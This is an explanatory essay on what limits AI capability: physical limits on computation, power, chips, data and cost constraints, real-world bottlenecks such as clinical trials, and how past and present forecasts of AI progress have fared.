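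AI models can learn from new material placed in a prompt. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, all in a single prompt. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model had seen almost none of it in training. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but did worse translating Kalamang into English. Aycock and colleagues (2024) later found that nearly all the benefit in such experiments comes from the translated sentences rather than the grammatical explanations. A company that wants AI to learn its practices may therefore do better to supply examples of past work than a manual.

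Missing information about events after training is the easiest gap to fill, because models can search the web. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38% from memory, and a version with web search scored 90%. False or contradictory reports can mislead models that search, as they can mislead people. The gap barely affects some expert work. Most of the newest 56 cases in Microsoft's 2025 study appeared after the models it tested were trained, but the models did at least as well on those as on the older ones, because the diseases were not new.

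### Joining distant fields

A system trained on the literature of every field might find connections that no specialist would, as Don Swanson did when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. To test this idea, Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) trained a simple language program on the summaries of scientific papers, mostly about materials, published up to a certain year. They used it to identify materials that might turn heat into electricity, although no one had yet published research on using them this way. Over the next five years, researchers were about eight times as likely to study one of its top 50 suggestions as a randomly chosen material. This result shows that the old papers contained unused clues, but it doesn't show that all the materials worked, and the fields involved were closely related.

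Sometimes AI's broad knowledge only helps it find what somebody already knew. In October 2025, mathematicians using GPT-5 found published solutions to about ten problems that a well-known website listed as open because its owner hadn't come across the papers. This was useful, since a solution helps very little if nobody can find it, but it wasn't a new discovery. The mathematical results of 2026, such as the solutions to two unrelated problems that used Roman Sauer's technique, are better evidence because nobody had solved those problems before.

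The answer is less clear in biology. In 2025, Google's "AI co-scientist" took two days to propose how certain pieces of viral DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and hadn't published it. But *New Scientist* pointed out that an earlier paper by the same group, which the system had access to, contained much of the answer.

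Ideas that look original don't always produce good research. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts judge research ideas about language models without knowing their source, and the experts rated AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea. Once reviewers could see the results, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

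## What do physics, energy, data and the pace of experiments allow?

The researchers who tested AI's ideas needed more than 100 hours for each one. Even a brilliant idea takes time to test, and producing ideas takes chips and electricity, so a very capable AI could still face limits outside its software. Physics sets the outermost limits, which apply to brains as well as computers.

### The minimum energy for a computation

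In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the laws of motion don't let the old value simply vanish, so it ends up in the random movement of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy for each bit is

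kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 physicists measured the heat from erasing a single bit for the first time.

At Landauer's limit, a brain's 20 watts (20 joules a second) would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Nobody knows how much computation a brain does. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and made several estimates. The main one starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other. If each cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to model each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely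 than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

Two of Nvidia's AI chips provide a comparison. The H100 came out in 2022, and the B200 about two years later.

| | Power | Operations a second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit (bits erased) | 20 W | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Brain (Carlsmith's range) | 20 W | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
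| H100 | 700 W | 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹² |

An H100 therefore does about as many operations a second as Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, but uses 35 times as much power.

The first row counts erased bits, and one arithmetic operation erases many of them. Carlsmith calculates that, with circuits of the usual design, 20 watts at Landauer's limit would power about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second. That is still more than 200,000 times as many operations per joule as the B200 performs.

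Present chip technology can't get that far. A bit that held only the minimum energy would flip at random from heat, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times more. A chip also uses energy to charge its wires, and some current leaks away. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up these energy uses and estimates that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. AI chips have doubled in efficiency roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about two decades.

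Other designs might go further, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which never erase anything. Engineers have built small circuits that save energy this way. But a computer still has to erase its errors, so in practice it will always give off some heat.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) concludes from similar figures that physics allows an ordinary device to compute as much as a brain, but that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers will take a lot of energy. Data centres have access to a lot of energy. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power 50 million brains or nearly 600,000 H100s, counting the chips' cooling and supporting equipment.

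None of this shows what a machine will be able to do. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody knew how to make it do a person's job. Finding the right software can take far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image-recognition network that needed a billion times as many operations to train as to classify one picture. Memory and the speed of moving data matter too. A better method might also need far fewer operations than the estimates for the brain.

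### How fast can matter compute?

Physics also limits speed. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. He concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Lloyd notes that critics accused him of misreading the uncertainty principle, and uses a later theorem instead. It says that a system with average energy E needs at least

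πħ/2E

seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter went into computing, this would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

A computer at this limit would have to turn its whole mass into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Even the larger figure may not be a strict limit. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan argued that a quantum computer could, in principle, perform each step with arbitrarily little energy.

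Even at such speeds, brute-force search could take far too long. At one tour per operation, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 4 × 10²¹ years to check every tour of 60 cities.

The speed of light causes delays in large computers. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100 chip's clock. It takes about 6,000 ticks to cross a kilometre-long data centre, so engineers have to divide the work into parts that rarely wait for one another. The problem is worse in brains, because even fast nerve signals travel at only about 100 metres a second. Light travels about 450 kilometres in the time such a signal takes to cross a brain.

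### Power and chips

Practical limits will bind much sooner than these. In August 2024, when the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether that growth could last. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as large as the run that produced GPT-4. The ranges for each constraint were wide:

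| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The constraint in the last row is that a model processes data layer by layer and has to finish one update before it starts the next. Adding more chips can't shorten that sequence indefinitely.

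Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be about 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

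Since then, data centres' computing capacity has grown quickly, though not quite as fast as the computing power used for training once did. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

If the largest training run used 10²⁶ operations in 2025, growth of fourfold a year would bring it to about 10²⁹ in five years, half of Epoch AI's figure. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring it only to about 10²⁸. For a while, a company can increase its computing power faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they have room to do this. But if their use grew fourfold a year while the supply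 grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within about three years.

Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four to five. Companies therefore have to commit money to the largest sites before they know whether their next model will be profitable.

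Memory chips are another bottleneck. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, compared with around ten million human researchers in the world. A shortage at this scale would limit how much work AI does more than how difficult that work can be.

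### Text and money

People have been predicting a shortage of training text for years. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay in Understanding AI, cites an estimate that about 9 trillion words of high-quality text were available and that models might reach this limit around 2026. Models have kept improving. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis counted about 500 trillion words on the indexed web, though much of it is poor quality, and added images, video and AI-written text as further sources.

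*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text for training will run out around 2027 to 2029, about when it expects growth in computing power to slow sharply. It warns that progress might then take decades if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that models already have. The mathematical results of 2026 make that less likely, but a shortage of text could still matter in fields where answers are hard to check.

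Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates that better software also reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, by about sixfold a year. Progress could therefore continue even if growth in computing power slowed, though research on better software also needs computing power for its experiments.

Money may limit growth before physics or text does. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, so six gigawatts would cost nearly $230 billion. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. But in August Epoch AI argued, using Anthropic as its example, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

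By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing, and that figure was quadrupling annually. Three more years at that pace would take it to about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly Italy's GDP. Investors might pay for some of that if AI earned enough, but growth this fast can't last long.

### The falling cost of the same ability

The best models cost more and more to develop, but matching the performance of older ones quickly becomes cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

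At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Cost is the clearest example of a practical limit that changes over time. If a person would charge $100 for the same work, AI would go from costing ten times as much to costing less within a year.

The price falls fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower overall decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Readers of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, and that benchmark prices leave out the failed attempts and human checking that real work includes. Checking will probably get cheaper much more slowly than the AI's work.

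### Does the outside world set the pace?

Even if intelligence became cheap and abundant, the pace of the rest of the world might still limit what it could achieve. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked how much a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would achieve. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than most Nobel laureates and 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

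Amodei listed several things that could hold AI back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Sometimes the data doesn't exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few experimental results to choose between their many ideas. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster is. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change slow progress, and some things are physically impossible. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because he thought intelligence would gradually find ways around many of these obstacles.

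A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law shows how demanding that forecast is. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four for research and six for trials. If AI does the research 100 times faster, the drug still takes just over six years. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up work that accounts for at least 90% of the original time.

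But the formula describes one project, and a field can also progress by running more projects at once or choosing better ones. About 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

Understanding AI is more sceptical. It argues that inventions depend on trial and error, which is slow and needs other people's help, and gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for the light bulb's filament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer would pick designs that work even if some measurements are slightly wrong, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. It is unknown how often such designs are possible.

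Laboratories have already replaced some experiments with predictions. Over about five decades, biologists worked out the shapes of roughly 200,000 proteins, often spending months or years on one. In 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The predictions vary in accuracy. AlphaFold could make them only because it had learned from the shapes biologists had already measured. For most questions in biology, nobody has collected such a large and consistent set of results.

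Robots can collect more data. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Each reaction takes hours and a machine can measure the result, so AI could learn from many rounds quickly.

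Automation helps less when the results are hard to interpret. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. They attributed the mistaken claim partly to its software, which had misread the X-ray patterns it used to identify the materials.

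Trials in people are harder to speed up. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. This work took about 18 months, ending in early 2021. In 2025 the company published a trial with 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some, but the drug still needed larger trials. AI had shortened the design stage, but testing had already taken more than twice as long as that stage.

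Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how much of the delay in developing a vaccine comes from institutions. Scientists settled its design in January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and US regulators authorised it 11 months later. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years. This one was faster partly because governments paid for factories before the results were in and regulators let stages of testing overlap. The last trial gave 30,000 people the vaccine or a placebo and had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have been faster, but the authorities decided against it. An AI could have recommended any of these choices, but people would still have had to agree to them.

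For such reasons, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance less than the digital parts by 2030, though it adds that this will give people a strong incentive to remove the bottlenecks. Some delays will still be hard to remove. To learn whether a drug makes people live longer, researchers can either follow them for decades or find a marker in the blood that predicts how long they will live. AI could look for such a marker in samples stored years ago by long-running studies, but it would still have to show that a drug that improves the marker also lengthens life.

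## How have past claims about AI's limits fared, and what do forecasters expect?

People have been predicting what AI will never do, or won't do soon, since before the field had a name. Many of these predictions were wrong, and so were many forecasts of rapid success.

In 1950, Turing listed sixteen things that people said no machine would ever do. They included learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, doing something really new, being friendly, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, making someone fall in love with it, and making mistakes.

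Machines have since done several of these things. They learn from experience and use words properly, and some people say they have fallen in love with chatbots. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are new by any ordinary standard. Machines also make mistakes, which are now one of the main complaints about AI. Turing had replied that a machine that works perfectly can still reach false conclusions if it generalises from examples, which is how language models learn.

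Some of the other items can't be tested by watching what a machine does. A chatbot could describe the taste of strawberries perfectly, and a critic could still deny that it enjoys them.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. No program managed this by then. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Questioners were right only 27% of the time, so the model met Turing's threshold about 25 years later than he predicted.

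### Why failed predictions are easy to find

Some failed predictions about AI's limits are well known:

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, 1979 | Any program that can beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997 | Computers may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later |
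| Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, economists, 2004 | It is hard to imagine finding the rules a driver follows when turning across oncoming traffic | Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |

Lists like this exaggerate how often sceptics are wrong, because people rarely retell predictions that came true, such as one made in 1990 that a robot housekeeper was more than 30 years away. Suppose people make 100 predictions that AI won't do something within ten years, and 80 of them come true. If writers remember 18 of the 20 wrong predictions and only four of the 80 correct ones, 82% of the remembered predictions will be wrong.

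Claims that AI will "never" do something look even worse. Unless someone proves such a claim, it can only stay open or be refuted by a new machine, however good the judgment behind it.

The record of past predictions can only test how well people judge which tasks are out of AI's reach. Failed predictions can't refute a theorem. Programs have beaten people at chess and Go, but this doesn't affect the proof that no program can solve the halting problem in general. The best evidence comes from predictions that researchers collected before anyone knew the outcomes, because the correct ones can't be left out of the count.

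### Predictions collected in advance

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 about when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. The table gives the years by which the researchers expected a 50% chance of success on six of these tasks.

| Task | Predicted year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
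| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 | Robots were still much slower |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | Language models could do this by about 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
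| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | AI did most of this in 2026 |

DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best student scored 90. The last prediction isn't completely settled, because the question also required AI to think up the theorems, and AI has mostly proved theorems that people had already proposed. Researchers in Berkeley reported in 2022 that their laundry-folding robot took nearly two minutes per garment, which was fast for a robot at the time.

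Even well-calibrated researchers would have predicted about half of the tasks too early. But these researchers predicted success on the Putnam about 25 years too late and publishable theorems more than 30 years too late, while they expected laundry too soon. The size and direction of these errors suggest they may have assumed that what is hard for people is hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned in the 1980s that the reverse is often true, because it is easier to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

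In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI and other subjects. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

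The forecasts were also too low on three tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. Language models improved faster than expected, which explains all four misses, so the errors amount to fewer than four separate mistakes. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all new inventions. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

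Some later forecasts of AI progress were much better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that many of these forecasters were junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI fairly soon. They were predicting only one year ahead, and extending a trend often works well over that span.

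### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Fortnow was impressed, but he wrote in Computational Complexity on 10 June that "a huge chasm" separated Erdős's conjectures from the Millennium Prize problems. "AI will continue to improve, but there are limits," he added.

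That September, OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium problems. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a second, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, probably more than people had ever written in the language it uses. By the next day, independent mathematicians had checked the proof with several programs.

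If there was a chasm, AI crossed it in only three months, though Fortnow had not said that AI would never solve a Millennium problem. A person also played an important part in the second success. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

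In the same post, Fortnow predicted that nobody, human or machine, would settle P versus NP in his lifetime. Nobody had by early December, though six months is a short test of a prediction about a lifetime. His main reason was that nobody had a workable approach to the problem, which is as much an obstacle for people as for AI. One reader replied that the shortest proof might combine ideas from three or four very different areas of mathematics. An AI could be expert in all of them, even if no person is.

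Most other forecasters also expected the Millennium problems to remain unsolved for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. They gave a median chance of 10% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

Many forecasters who gave low chances thought the problems needed deep new concepts, which the language models of the time couldn't produce. A mathematician pointed out that olympiad problems take an afternoon and have known solutions, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others gave low chances because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and payment, so their forecasts don't show that they doubted AI's ability.

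Forecasts can also stay conservative because a question sets strict conditions. In June 2026, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. The question requires that an AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann hypothesis is no longer open, but Alpöge's proof meets neither condition.

### Promises that AI didn't keep

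Predictions of success have a poor record too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes Chalmers's observation that the pioneers of each new method have tended to be too optimistic about it, and that disappointment has followed.

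In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would be better at the job within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%. The clinic also uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

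The number of radiologists is an imperfect measure of how well AI reads scans. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out some procedures. Hospitals may also order more scans if they become cheaper. But Hinton's advice was about training radiologists, and a hospital that followed it would now be short of staff.

By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had judged five prominent predictions that AI would succeed. Four had failed, including Hinton's and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. The one that came true was an olympiad gold medal by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The site deliberately tracks the loudest predictions, so its count probably makes optimists look worse than they are.

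A prediction that misses its deadline may still come true later. One of the four failed predictions was Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, though other firms may be far behind.

Predictions of long delays can be partly right. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that he suspected human-level AI would take hundreds of years. AI Impacts lists two tasks that sceptics of that period cited as evidence of slow progress: using a robot arm skilfully and answering open-ended questions. Language models now routinely answer open-ended questions, but robots still handle objects much less well than people do. Brooks's forecast can't be judged until somebody builds human-level AI or a very long time has passed.

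### "Never" and "not soon"

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reproduce the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Computers hadn't reached that level by 2022, so the 17 per cent who chose 20 years were far too early and the quarter who chose more than 50 years were right.

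At a conference in 2006, 41% of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. A much smaller share answered "never" in 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom asked 170 experts by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 1.2% answered "never" for a 10% chance, 4.1% for 50% and 16.5% for 90%.

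Someone who answers "never" only for 90% probability may think human-level AI is likely, but doesn't expect it to ever be that certain. The 1.2%, or two people, came closest to saying it was impossible. We can't tell from the two surveys how much opinion changed, because the respondents were different people answering different questions, and simulating every aspect of intelligence is a much higher bar than doing most jobs.

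Larger surveys have since concentrated on dates:

| When | Who answered | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 experts | AI can do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | the same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | the same | 2047 |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the last two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they also asked some of the researchers when AI would be able to do every job, and the answer was 2116. It is hard to explain why this is decades later than the forecast for every task, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every task within 17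 years when they were given a probability and asked for the year, but within 34 years when they were given a year and asked for the probability.

These surveys also can't separate "never" from "very late". Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the chance of success rising over time. This type of curve always approaches 100% eventually, so someone who thinks the milestone is impossible appears in the results as expecting it in the distant future.

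In its most recent forecasts of this kind, from April and May 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times what people cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, experts expect it around 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

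The headline year of 2050 applies only if AI reaches the milestone this century. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. The 20% chance that AI doesn't reach the milestone this century reflects people who think general intelligence is impossible, expect it after 2100, or expect the panel to disagree about whether it has arrived.

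The panel made these forecasts before AI solved its first Millennium problem, and they may already be out of date. The experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In February, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to beat their own benchmark score in 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). AI matched that score in July, though many of those surveyed had said that beating it wouldn't mean much.

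In 2025 LEAP also asked its experts which weaknesses the panel would still consider serious in 2030. The median expert expected 20% of the panel to name long-term memory, 30% shallow reasoning and 35% hallucination. The figure was 50% for both applying knowledge to unfamiliar problems and working in the physical world, and highest, at 55%, for a group of abilities that includes recognising one's own ignorance and continuing to learn. Experts disagreed widely about all of these, and those who expected the problems to last often said that AI would need a new design. Few treated them as permanent limits on every possible machine.

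### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Much of the disagreement about dates comes from differing views on whether AI will speed up AI research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that this hadn't happened to any significant degree at its laboratory. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the code there, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and investment.

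However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two accounts may be compatible. Suppose AI doubles how much work each researcher gets done, but the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last. AI would then account for half of the work, and progress would continue at the same rate. The 88% figure also doesn't show how much human time each change took, which could be a minute or a day. The steady index is the stronger evidence, because the company measured it, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression and has an interest in making the laboratory sound successful. But an index of finished models may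 be slow to reflect a change that began in the autumn.

Progress may also slow because people decide to slow it. In September 2026 Amodei urged AI developers to slow down until safety research could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman later said much the same.

### Can the chance be zero?

A few people in the field still rule out artificial general intelligence. At a Harvard panel in September 2026, Ken Archer, who leads work on responsible AI products at Microsoft, described himself as "p-zero on artificial general intelligence", meaning he gives it a probability of zero. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Archer said people who forecast superintelligence don't know enough about how science progresses. He compared them to physicists in the 1700s who thought their subject was nearly complete.

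Jackson Kernion, who leads Anthropic's human feedback program, disagreed. He said language models differ from people more in experience than in ability, because they lack the continuous experience a person brings to every conversation.

Archer's comparison is a good reason to expect AI researchers to meet problems they haven't thought of. But the physicists were wrong about how much remained to discover, and physics went on to achieve far more than they imagined. The comparison is therefore much better support for the claim that AI researchers will take longer than expected than for the claim that they will never succeed.

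A probability of exactly zero is also a much stronger claim than a very small one. By the standard rule for updating on evidence, the odds of a hypothesis after a new observation are

old odds × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Someone who puts the odds that general intelligence is possible at one in a million will reach even odds after two independent observations that are each a thousand times more likely if it is possible than if it isn't, but nothing AI does can change the view of someone who starts at zero.

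Only a proof could justify that much certainty. Landgrebe and Smith believe they have one, based on the complexity of the brain, but readers should allow for the chance that it is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure they are right, and who would otherwise think general intelligence as likely as not, should still give it a 5% chance.
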